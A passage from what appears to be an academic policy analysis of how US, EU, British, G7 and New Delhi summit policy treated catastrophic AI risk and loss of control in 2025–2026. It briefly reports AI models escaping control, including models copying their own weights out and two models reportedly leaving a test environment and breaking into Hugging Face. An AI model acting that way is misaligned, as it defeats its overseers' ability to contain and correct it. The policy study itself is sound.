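Three weeks before the plan appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from the president's budget bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium in the bill, and the House had passed it. As Kraus points out, they offered no federal laws to replace the state ones. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reports that a late compromise would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, but it collapsed during the voting.

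Concern about catastrophic AI risk played little visible part in the moratorium's defeat. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that the Republican dissenters worried about deepfake videos, jobs and states' rights. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the Democrat Maria Cantwell spoke of consumer protection and gave robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as examples. The vote nonetheless preserved the states' power to legislate on frontier AI.

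California used that power within three months. On September 29, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier and then convened a working group to suggest something better. The new bill followed the group's report. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

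California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. It also protects employee whistleblowers. According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, companies must also send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of great harm, and the causes it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Its enactment put loss of control into binding American law eight months after Trump revoked the federal order that mentioned it.

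On December 11, 2025, Trump responded to state AI laws in The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He declared that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies could win only without cumbersome regulation. He objected that state laws made companies comply with fifty different sets of rules, that some forced ideological bias into models, and that some reached beyond the state's borders. The only example he named was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

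The order set several agencies to work against the states:

- The Attorney General would create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" laws within 90 days and make the states that had them ineligible for some of their remaining federal broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
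- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that displaces conflicting state ones.

Trump did not mention catastrophic risk. He told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but exempt those on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. He did not list laws against catastrophe among the exemptions, although he allowed for "other topics". He also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws whose reporting duties might violate the Constitution. California's law was an obvious candidate because it consists largely of reporting duties. The national reporting standard could have become a federal version of California's rules or a means of canceling them.

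The administration published its legislative proposal, The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March 2026. It asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "inherently interstate" with "key foreign policy and national security implications", and from punishing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. It also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. National security agencies would handle frontier models, and would need enough technical capacity to understand them and plans to "mitigate potential concerns". This recommendation appears between one on scams against the elderly and one on grants for small businesses.

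In its recommendations to Congress, the White House cited security as a reason to stop state legislatures from regulating frontier AI. If Congress agreed, citizens worried about a dangerous model would lose the public reports that California required and would have to trust agencies that do much of their work in secret. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* stresses that the recommendations are not binding and give the executive branch no instructions.

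The campaign had produced little by spring. The Justice Department announced its task force on January 9, 2026 (Baker Botts, *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*). But in late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's list, the broadband conditions and the trade commission's statement were all more than a month overdue. In June, Levy's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026) found no sign that the administration had sued a state over its AI law or withheld money from one.

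Informal pressure worked better, at least in Republican states. Utah legislators were considering a bill modeled on the laws of California and New York, which require developers to plan against disasters such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. The White House told them in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill stalled. This is the most direct evidence that federal officials tried to stop a law specifically about catastrophic risk. They had promised to leave alone state laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers and children, but had made no such promise about laws on catastrophic risk.

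Levy reports that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill that adds an independent audit to the California model, and it was awaiting the governor's signature in June.

### Which forms fit?

The misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons remained part of federal security politics after Trump revoked Biden's order. CAISI's mandate still included testing for these dangers, the Action Plan added safeguards for biology, and the March framework assigned frontier models to security agencies. The government weakened its response by giving up its power to demand information from developers, but it still described the danger as a security problem, so this part of AI risk was not silenced.

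Silencing better describes how policy treated loss of control, but still only in part. Biden's definition of a dangerous model had included escape from human control, and officials removed that language without giving any finding that the danger had shrunk. However, the Action Plan proposed research on control, and people who feared losing control could take their case to a state legislature and win. The evidence for silencing would have been much stronger if the moratorium had passed, because it would have barred state legislatures from acting on the issue for a decade while Congress left it alone.

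Replacement is more convincing here than it was for Vance's speech. Regulation is a better candidate for the new threat than China or ideological bias, since rivalry with China was already a security matter and bias remained a complaint about products. In January 2025, the administration called rules a barrier to innovation. It later called them dangerous, and by December it was presenting state laws as an obstacle in a race against adversaries that the country "must" win. This shift was connected to the fading of the older fear, because the rules under attack included those written to prevent catastrophe.

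This is not a complete replacement, because the administration did not use exceptional powers. In December, Trump used an executive order to pursue a goal that the Senate had rejected almost unanimously five months earlier, and he justified it by the AI race. That strains normal politics, but he told the task force to go to court, where judges would decide, limited the funding conditions to what federal law allowed, and asked Congress for a statute. No official suspended a state law or declared an emergency over regulation.

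| Act | What became of catastrophic risk | Closest form | How firmly it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 orders | The reporting duty went, and the cyber emergency stayed | Stabilization, in the looser sense | Moderately |
| Creation of CAISI, June 2025 | A technical body kept misuse; loss of control dropped out of the stated mandate | None for misuse; silencing for loss of control | Firmly for misuse, weakly for loss of control |
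| Moratorium, defeated July 2025 | The states kept their power to legislate on it | None, because it failed | Firmly |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Misuse stayed a security risk; control became a research problem | Partial replacement, by the danger of regulation | Moderately |
| December 2025 order | No mention, and no protection for state laws about it | Replacement, with an attempt at silencing | Moderately for replacement, weakly for silencing |
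| March 2026 framework | Proposed transfer to national security agencies | None, because the issue would stay in security politics | Firmly, though only as a proposal |

Rearticulation is not in the table because no federal act offered a political solution to the AI fears of 2023. The proposed screening of synthetic DNA and RNA would be a small part of such a solution if agencies enforced it.

The state laws come closest to what the Copenhagen School meant by desecuritization. California's legislators discussed catastrophe as a reason for disclosure rules, lost to a veto, and accepted a weaker bill. Illinois revived audits, one of the stricter ideas California had left out. A law that lets companies write their own safety frameworks may prove too weak for the danger it addresses. But it lets voters and companies bargain over that danger in public, which federal policy in these months mostly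 did not.

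## How did European Union policy treat AI risk after Paris?

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law that covers frontier AI, entered into force in August 2024, six months before the Paris summit. After the summit, the EU dropped a planned companion law on liability, postponed much of the Act and promised large sums for computing centers. But it kept the Act's duties on loss of control and large-scale misuse, and began enforcing them in August 2026. EU leaders had stopped speaking of catastrophe while the law still covered these risks, so their language and the law may need different classifications.

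### How the AI Act treats frontier models

Most of the AI Act regulates AI by its use, with strict rules for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which could do serious damage across the EU to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Joe Biden's executive order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception.

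Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The preamble lists dangers including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and failures of control when a model does not follow human intentions.

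The EU's AI Act regulates AI risk through ordinary law. The EU based the Act mainly on its power to harmonize rules for the single market and excluded systems used only for military or national security purposes. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, who can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market, a power similar to those European authorities have long had over unsafe toys and machinery.

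The timing of the EU's AI Act complicates any claim that Paris moved AI risk into normal politics. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement. Lawmakers added the duties for the most capable models during negotiations that ended in December 2023, after France and other governments had pressed for lighter rules. Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning during those negotiations. In response to the risk, she proposed a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modeled on the UN's climate panel (ANSA, 2023). The alarm may have helped get the duties into the law, but European politicians had written their fears into legislation more than a year before the summit.

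### The liability directive and the investment plan

On February 11, 2025, the day JD Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission adopted its work program for the year. In an annex, it listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the proposal. Officials had almost certainly prepared the document before Vance spoke, so his speech probably does not explain the decision.

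The Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI sue for damages. A claimant usually has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is hard when the cause lies inside a system the claimant cannot inspect. Under the directive, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases they could also have presumed that the fault caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise.

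Claimants now depend on national law and on the EU's revised rules for defective products, which cover software and which member states must apply from December 9, 2026. Those rules allow claims for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination. Withdrawing the proposed directive left the duties on frontier models unchanged, but it removed a proposed way for injured people to hold companies to account. This resembles silencing only slightly, because the directive had never become law and people could still go to court.

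Two months later, the Commission turned the investment promises from Paris into a program. In the AI Continent Action Plan of April 9, 2025, it proposed up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and set out to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. It treated the AI Act mainly as something companies needed help to follow, and promised a service desk for their questions and a consultation on where the rules caused uncertainty or hindered adoption. The plan left the Act's duties unchanged, but by the end of the year the Commission had proposed postponing some of them.

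### What the code of practice asks of developers

The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk but does not specify how. The Commission left the details to a code of practice, which thirteen independent experts wrote with input from more than a thousand participants from industry, research and civil society. The code appeared on July 10, 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk.

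Under the safety chapter, a developer must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer writes a framework that defines levels of risk and states which ones the developer will accept. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the result with those levels, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the developer has to add safeguards and assess the model again before going further, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already in use.

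The developer reports all this to the AI Office and must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, these breaches include the theft of a model's weights and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

The procedure closely follows the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 and, like them, can require a developer not to proceed. Companies still define their own thresholds, but they now have to defend them to a regulator. The review promised for Paris never took place, but five months later European officials had a document they could use to check companies.

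Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed, while Meta declined. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, so at least one developer seems to have found the passages on catastrophe easier to accept than other parts of the code.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

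In Brussels, an omnibus is a bill that amends several laws at once. In September 2025, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that more were coming, including a digital one, according to Tech Policy Press' *State of the Union 2025* (2025). Before the speech, 470 organizations had warned her that the Commission's simplification program "really means 'deregulation'". They feared for labor rights, digital rights and environmental protection.

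The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on November 19, 2025, with one bill for the AI Act and another for data protection and related laws. It argued that companies could not yet comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules because the technical standards were late. Many governments were also late in setting up the required contact points for market surveillance. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of theirs, although the deadline was the previous August. Gao (2026) reports this figure in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, citing a European Parliament briefing.

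The EU adopted the amendments to the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, in time to stop the high-risk rules from taking effect in August 2026. These are the main dates:

| Part of the law | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain manipulative systems and social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
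| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels for chatbots, deepfakes and other AI content | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged, except that systems already on the market have until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
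| Ban on AI that makes sexual content without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The duties on frontier models remained intact. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission, when announcing the start of enforcement, said developers of the most advanced models must address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, harmful manipulation and "loss of human control". The last of these had disappeared from the Paris statement and from the stated mandate of the American testing center.

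The delays mostly affected protections against harms that people already suffer. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and the people affected must wait another sixteen months for the rules. This is almost the reverse of the Paris agenda, where governments took up jobs and inequality but left out the dangers of frontier models. The contrast is imperfect because the high-risk category also includes AI that helps run critical infrastructure, where a failure could harm many people at once.

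The difference has a practical explanation. Few companies train models above the threshold, most of them had signed the code, and their duties had already taken effect. The high-risk rules reach thousands of firms that had yet to begin complying. Critics also saw a political explanation. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, who accused the Commission of having "teamed up with the tech industry" to deregulate. If he is right, the lobbying still left the duties on catastrophic risk unchanged.

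### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, gain access to the models, order changes, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may also evaluate a model before release, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission also opened a channel for public complaints, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

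OpenAI confirmed that in July two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, but at the time the Commission could not yet punish anyone for breaking it. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its new powers more actively.

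The European Union has limited resources to enforce its AI Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about three times the size of the American safety institute in 2024, but the European unit has to check compliance with a law as well as run tests.

On August 24, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's analysis published in December, Mätzler treats the requests as a sign of active enforcement and notes that the "simple request for information" was less simple than its name suggests. The requests were also a cautious first step, since the office was checking companies' paperwork before testing their models, as regulators of banks and medicines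 often do with the firms and products they oversee.

### Ordinary law and an unsettled dispute

The AI Act comes close to meeting the original definition of desecuritization. Elected politicians debated catastrophic risk and wrote it into a statute, and companies bargained over the details. Members of the public can complain about violations, and a court can overrule the regulator. When the Commission wanted to relax the Act, it had to send a bill to Parliament and the member states. In the United States, Donald Trump revoked the equivalent duties by executive order on the first day of his second term.

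The public still plays a small part in how the duties work. Developers send their full safety reports to the AI Office and need to publish summaries only where this would help assess or reduce a systemic risk. Someone who suspects that a model is dangerous can file a complaint but will rarely have the evidence to support it. For frontier models, normal politics in Europe consists largely of correspondence between companies and specialist officials, with legislators complaining when something goes wrong. This makes the issue somewhat depoliticized, although it is still open to debate.

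European policy would count as rearticulation only if the law had addressed the fear, and European officials have not shown that it has. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also saw no "credible answer" to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system was under meaningful human control. The Commission can legally take such a model off the market, but Uuk's point is that it has not said when it would do so.

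However, leaders began to speak more about the dangers of AI. In Paris, von der Leyen had assured her audience that AI would be safe. Soares and Jahangir report that in her State of the Union speech of September 2026, she spoke of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of the increasing danger from models that improve themselves. She cited company heads who wanted to slow down work on such models. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said.

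Von der Leyen's warning fits stabilization in the looser sense. The dispute about how dangerous frontier AI might become had stayed in the background while European leaders talked about investment. When the evidence and the companies' tone changed, she could take up the dispute again within an existing legal framework, the AI Act, which she called "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place".

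Von der Leyen's new proposals stayed within normal politics. In its summary of the speech's initiatives, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission promised to convene the main frontier labs to discuss how Europe could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", and to work more with like-minded partners on evaluating models and giving early warning of danger. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked von der Leyen's copying of the rhetoric of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It is fair to ask who was setting the terms, since von der Leyen offered to support the companies' own efforts six weeks after her Commission had gained the power to give them orders.

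### Dependence on foreign technology

The leaders did not mention catastrophe in their speeches, but dependence on other countries became a prominent theme. Von der Leyen opened her *State of the Union 2025 Address* (2025) with the words "Europe is in a fight", which she described as a fight for a free and independent continent, and she presented European AI as essential to that independence. António Costa, president of the European Council of national leaders, included AI among the sectors Europe had to protect. In February 2026, he promised to map the EU's dependencies and reduce them by diversifying (Costa, *Remarks by President Antonio Costa at the press conference*, 2026).

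This is closer to securitization than anything the European leaders said about dependence in Paris. The referent object is Europe's ability to govern itself, and the threat has identifiable sources. In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) spoke of "an openly hostile world" and insisted that Europe's fate "must remain in the hands of Europeans". But she used "dangerous dependencies" to introduce a passage on raw materials from China, and "toxic dependency" for Russian fossil fuels. European politicians had first made this security argument about energy and trade, and then extended it to AI.

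The fear also had a recent military example. In October 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX throttled Ukraine's drones, which Volodymyr Zelensky said left civilians more exposed to Russian attack. Carolan (2026) reports in *Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* that Ukraine and its allies began looking for a replacement, but the planned European alternative to SpaceX's Starlink satellites was not expected before 2029. The dispute concerned communications rather than AI models, but it showed European leaders how a foreign supplier could affect a war, and a government that relied on a foreign model could imagine something similar happening to it.

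From early 2025, European leaders talked less about catastrophe and more about dependence, and the two changes were connected. The Commission wanted European companies to grow quickly, which gave it a reason both to build computing centers and to postpone rules. Speeches and budgets alone might suggest that the fear of losing independence had replaced the fear of AI.

The law does not support that conclusion, because it has continued to address the older fear. To reduce dependence, European leaders proposed funds, faster permits, public purchasing and a Cloud and AI Development Act rather than claiming exceptional powers. All of these proposals need money or votes that opponents can withhold. Critics have been free to attack the policy on its own terms. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society, warned that the Commission's cloud and AI plan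 relied on money nobody had secured and could leave Europe more dependent on foreign companies. It also thought the plan gave too little say to communities near new data centers. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute told Soares and Jahangir that the dependencies remained despite the new framing.

Von der Leyen herself softened the argument in September 2026, when she said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. That statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that dependence on foreign models threatened Europe's survival. Replacement therefore describes a change in what leaders emphasized, mainly in 2025 and early 2026, but it describes the law poorly.

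### The Dublin discussion

On November 13, 2026, EU leaders met in Dublin for what Costa believed was the first discussion of AI's opportunities and effects at their level. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement, briefed them. According to Carolan, the leaders would first discuss how Europe could become a "leading and sovereign player" in AI, then risks, safety, security and the international governance of advanced models.

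The preparatory note for the Dublin meeting emphasized Europe's reliance on overseas providers for computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models (EconoTimes, *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin*, 2026). The announcements that followed were more specific about capacity than about danger. Von der Leyen said she expected to mobilize about €30 billion for seven gigafactories, and estimated that technological sovereignty as a whole would need at least €500 billion (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). On the morning of the meeting, Stanciuc described the gigafactory plan as stalling (*EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, 2026).

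On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation and said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027. He did not announce a new limit on frontier models. Sovereignty came first in Dublin and had most of the money, but it was no longer the only topic. The leaders had also put the danger of advanced AI on their agenda and invited a scientist who fears human extinction to explain it, which the organizers in Paris had avoided doing in the main program.

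## Did Britain, the G7 and the New Delhi summit follow?

In the year after Paris, Britain dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. The word was also missing from a statement on AI by the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, and from the declaration of the next global summit, in New Delhi. Of the three cases, only New Delhi clearly repeats the Paris pattern. Britain narrowed its security work on AI without ending it, and the G7 leaders returned to the risks of advanced AI within a year.

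### Britain's AI Security Institute

British technology secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name, AI Security Institute, on February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defense and foreign policy. The Paris summit had ended three days earlier, and Britain had refused to sign its statement. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

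The institute already worked on weapons and cyberattacks, so the main addition was crime. A new team would research it with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

The government said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that his department dealt with those subjects elsewhere, through a program on bias and discrimination and its work on AI assurance. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better described priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is not quite right, because the institute had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, as Kraus points out. According to Opinio Juris, the institute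 also replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed references to "unequal outcomes".

Dropping bias from the institute's work was a loss for people who wanted it studied there. It was not desecuritization, because no British government had called biased AI a threat to survival and another part of the same ministry took over the subject.

Loss of control is the more important test. The press release did not mention it, but Kyle raised it ten days later in both the letter and the statement to Parliament. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks and that Britain must not ignore them. The signatories in Paris had mentioned neither the report nor the danger. Kyle's assurance shows that loss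 of control stayed within the institute's remit, but he named no projects or budget, so it does not show how much work the institute did on it. The AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, and its present mission, to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", is broad enough to include loss of control.

Kyle also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The American institute, renamed that June, was to look for covert malicious behavior only in foreign models.

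Critics thought the new name marked a deeper change. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted the partnership with the defense laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defense. This goes further than the announcement, which described the laboratory's role as helping to assess the risks of frontier AI. But it identifies a possible conflict of interest, since a government that wants to use a model has less reason to look hard for its faults.

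An institute can adopt the word "security" and still help desecuritize an issue, because the word alone does not make a securitizing move. A social security office, for example, pays pensions. Part of the institute's new work concerns fraud and child abuse, grave crimes that police and courts handle under ordinary law. That part belongs to normal politics despite the institute's name.

Kyle's language about misuse was closer to securitization. He promised to protect citizens from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", identifying both an adversary and a political order to defend. But he claimed no exceptional powers, and the announcement gave the institute no authority to compel developers. The renaming was therefore at most a modest securitizing move about misuse. It also shifted the referent object from humanity towards British citizens and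 their allies, much as Joe Biden's executive order had shifted it towards the United States.

This shift could still shrink public debate, even if the danger remains a government priority. Kyle promised to share the institute's research with allies, but researchers who work closely with intelligence agencies may have to keep some findings from the public.

Britain also supported the new vocabulary abroad. Opinio Juris reports that Britain and the United States proposed renaming the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and that the proposal was rejected. The United States then stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain helped lead both. On this evidence, Britain followed the United States more closely in changing its language than in withdrawing from cooperation.

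### The G7 and its Hiroshima code

The G7 leaders met in Canada in June 2025 and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus found no use of the word "safety" in it. The published text (G7, 2025) uses "safe" once, in the title of an earlier plan on AI at work, and "national security" twice. The leaders promised to speed up the use of AI in public services, help small businesses adopt it, prepare a work plan on AI and energy, and widen access for developing countries. They worried that AI could strain power grids, disrupt jobs and leave poorer countries behind.

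In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to Kraus, the code recommends testing models for biological threats and the ability to replicate themselves, and investing in cybersecurity and safety research. It also covers misinformation, climate and diversity. In their 2025 promises, the G7 leaders did not ask developers to reduce the dangers of frontier models.

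This comparison exaggerates the change, because a code for people who build powerful models will discuss danger more than a plan to help small firms buy software, which will focus on adoption. The leaders' own statements from different years are a fairer comparison. Kraus finds that G7 statements before ChatGPT mostly praised AI's benefits, yet in 2018 the leaders promised to encourage companies to address safety and "potential misuse". In 2024 they invited Pope Francis to speak, and he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The 2025 statement was more one-sided than what came out of the 2018 and 2024 summits.

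A word count can show that drafters avoided a term or found no use for it, but not what they believed. It also misses substitutes, such as the "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI that the G7 leaders wanted. JD Vance used "safety" five times in Paris, mostly to set the subject aside, so a simple count would misleadingly make him look more concerned about it than the G7.

Checking whether leaders promised to address each danger is a more reliable test. The G7 leaders made no promises about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so Kraus's conclusion that they had turned away from AI's risks is supported even without the count.

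But they did not abandon the Hiroshima code. They promised to publicize its reporting framework, through which companies tell the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, how they follow the code. The promise appears in a passage on building trust so that small firms can reassure their customers. The code, written to make developers more careful, had become a way to reassure buyers, though the two aims are compatible. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the framework was launched at the Paris summit and a second version was in preparation by early 2026.

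This resembles stabilization in the looser sense, because talk of danger faded while an arrangement for dealing with it remained in the background. The leaders soon returned to the subject at Évian, France, in June 2026, where they promised to work more closely together on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *G7-leiders zetten in op gezamenlijke aanpak van risico's rond AI* (2026). They also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", according to the summary in iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The scheme concerned access for countries other than the United States, so even this renewed attention to risk came with a concern about who would get the technology.

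### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth summit in the series and the first with a host from the Global South. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000 and describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said the government had opened it up to give more people access to leading thinkers on AI.

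The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) had 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The United States, Britain and China endorsed it, as did Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. It received far broader support than the Paris statement, but its supporters commit to less.

The New Delhi declaration does not use the words "safety" or "risk", and it does not mention catastrophic harm, misuse in weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control. The closest passage comes under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where the endorsers agree that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important" but do not explain what those aspects are. In response, they recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. They also recognize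 a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices whose use is voluntary.

The other parts cover access to computing, economic growth, science, social inclusion, skills and energy. The governments mostly "take note" of platforms and guidelines, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times.

The drafters settled the security passage before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated on February 10, already contains the final wording. As in Paris, speeches at the summit did not cause the warning's removal, though governments may have pressed for changes earlier.

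Unlike the Paris statement, the New Delhi declaration mentions no earlier summit that a government could cite to revive the subject of loss of control. This makes its treatment of the subject harder to call stabilization and, at least in the official text, closer to silencing.

Safety received more attention at the summit as a whole. Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report, which discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer agrees in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. Civil society groups held sessions on testing and governance. Brookings concludes that safety persisted as "an implementation challenge for testing and standards".

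That phrase describes a mild depoliticization, in which specialists work on a danger that ministers no longer discuss. Lene Hansen allowed that this arrangement can be useful, but her example was a disease with an affordable cure. AI testers had no comparable solution. Brookings reports that discussions in New Delhi showed how hard it is to test new capabilities, because models were outgrowing existing benchmarks. Leaving the problem to specialists makes less sense when they say their tests are falling behind.

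The organizers had a good answer to the charge of neglect, because much of the world feared being excluded from AI more than AI itself. Brookings attributes the shift towards wider use partly to that fear. As in Paris, a wider group of countries could put its own concerns first, which deserves credit. But that did not require leaving out the older danger, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon would endanger countries with or without data centers.

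### Why the United States could sign

Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" and welcomed the progression in the summits' names from safety to action to impact. But he doubted that the new names were "much more than cosmetic" and complained that too many international forums, such as a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

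Kratsios argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also said that bureaucratic control in the name of safety increases the danger of tyranny. This repeats the partial replacement in American policy, where officials had begun to present regulation itself as dangerous. His remedies were still those of normal politics: export programs, development finance, a volunteer corps of technical experts and an initiative on standards for AI agents.

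He told the delegates that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", yet the United States endorsed the declaration. Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new institutions. A less hopeful explanation is that the declaration contained little for Washington to reject. The Paris signatories had supported a dialogue and a scientific panel at the United Nations, while the New Delhi text leaves out the United Nations and includes a promise to respect national sovereignty.

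Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. In Paris it had complained that the statement did not sufficiently address national security, an objection that applies at least as strongly to a sentence about unspecified "security aspects". Either that complaint was only part of its reason for refusing in Paris, or Britain no longer thought the summits were the place to raise it.

### A separate track for advanced AI

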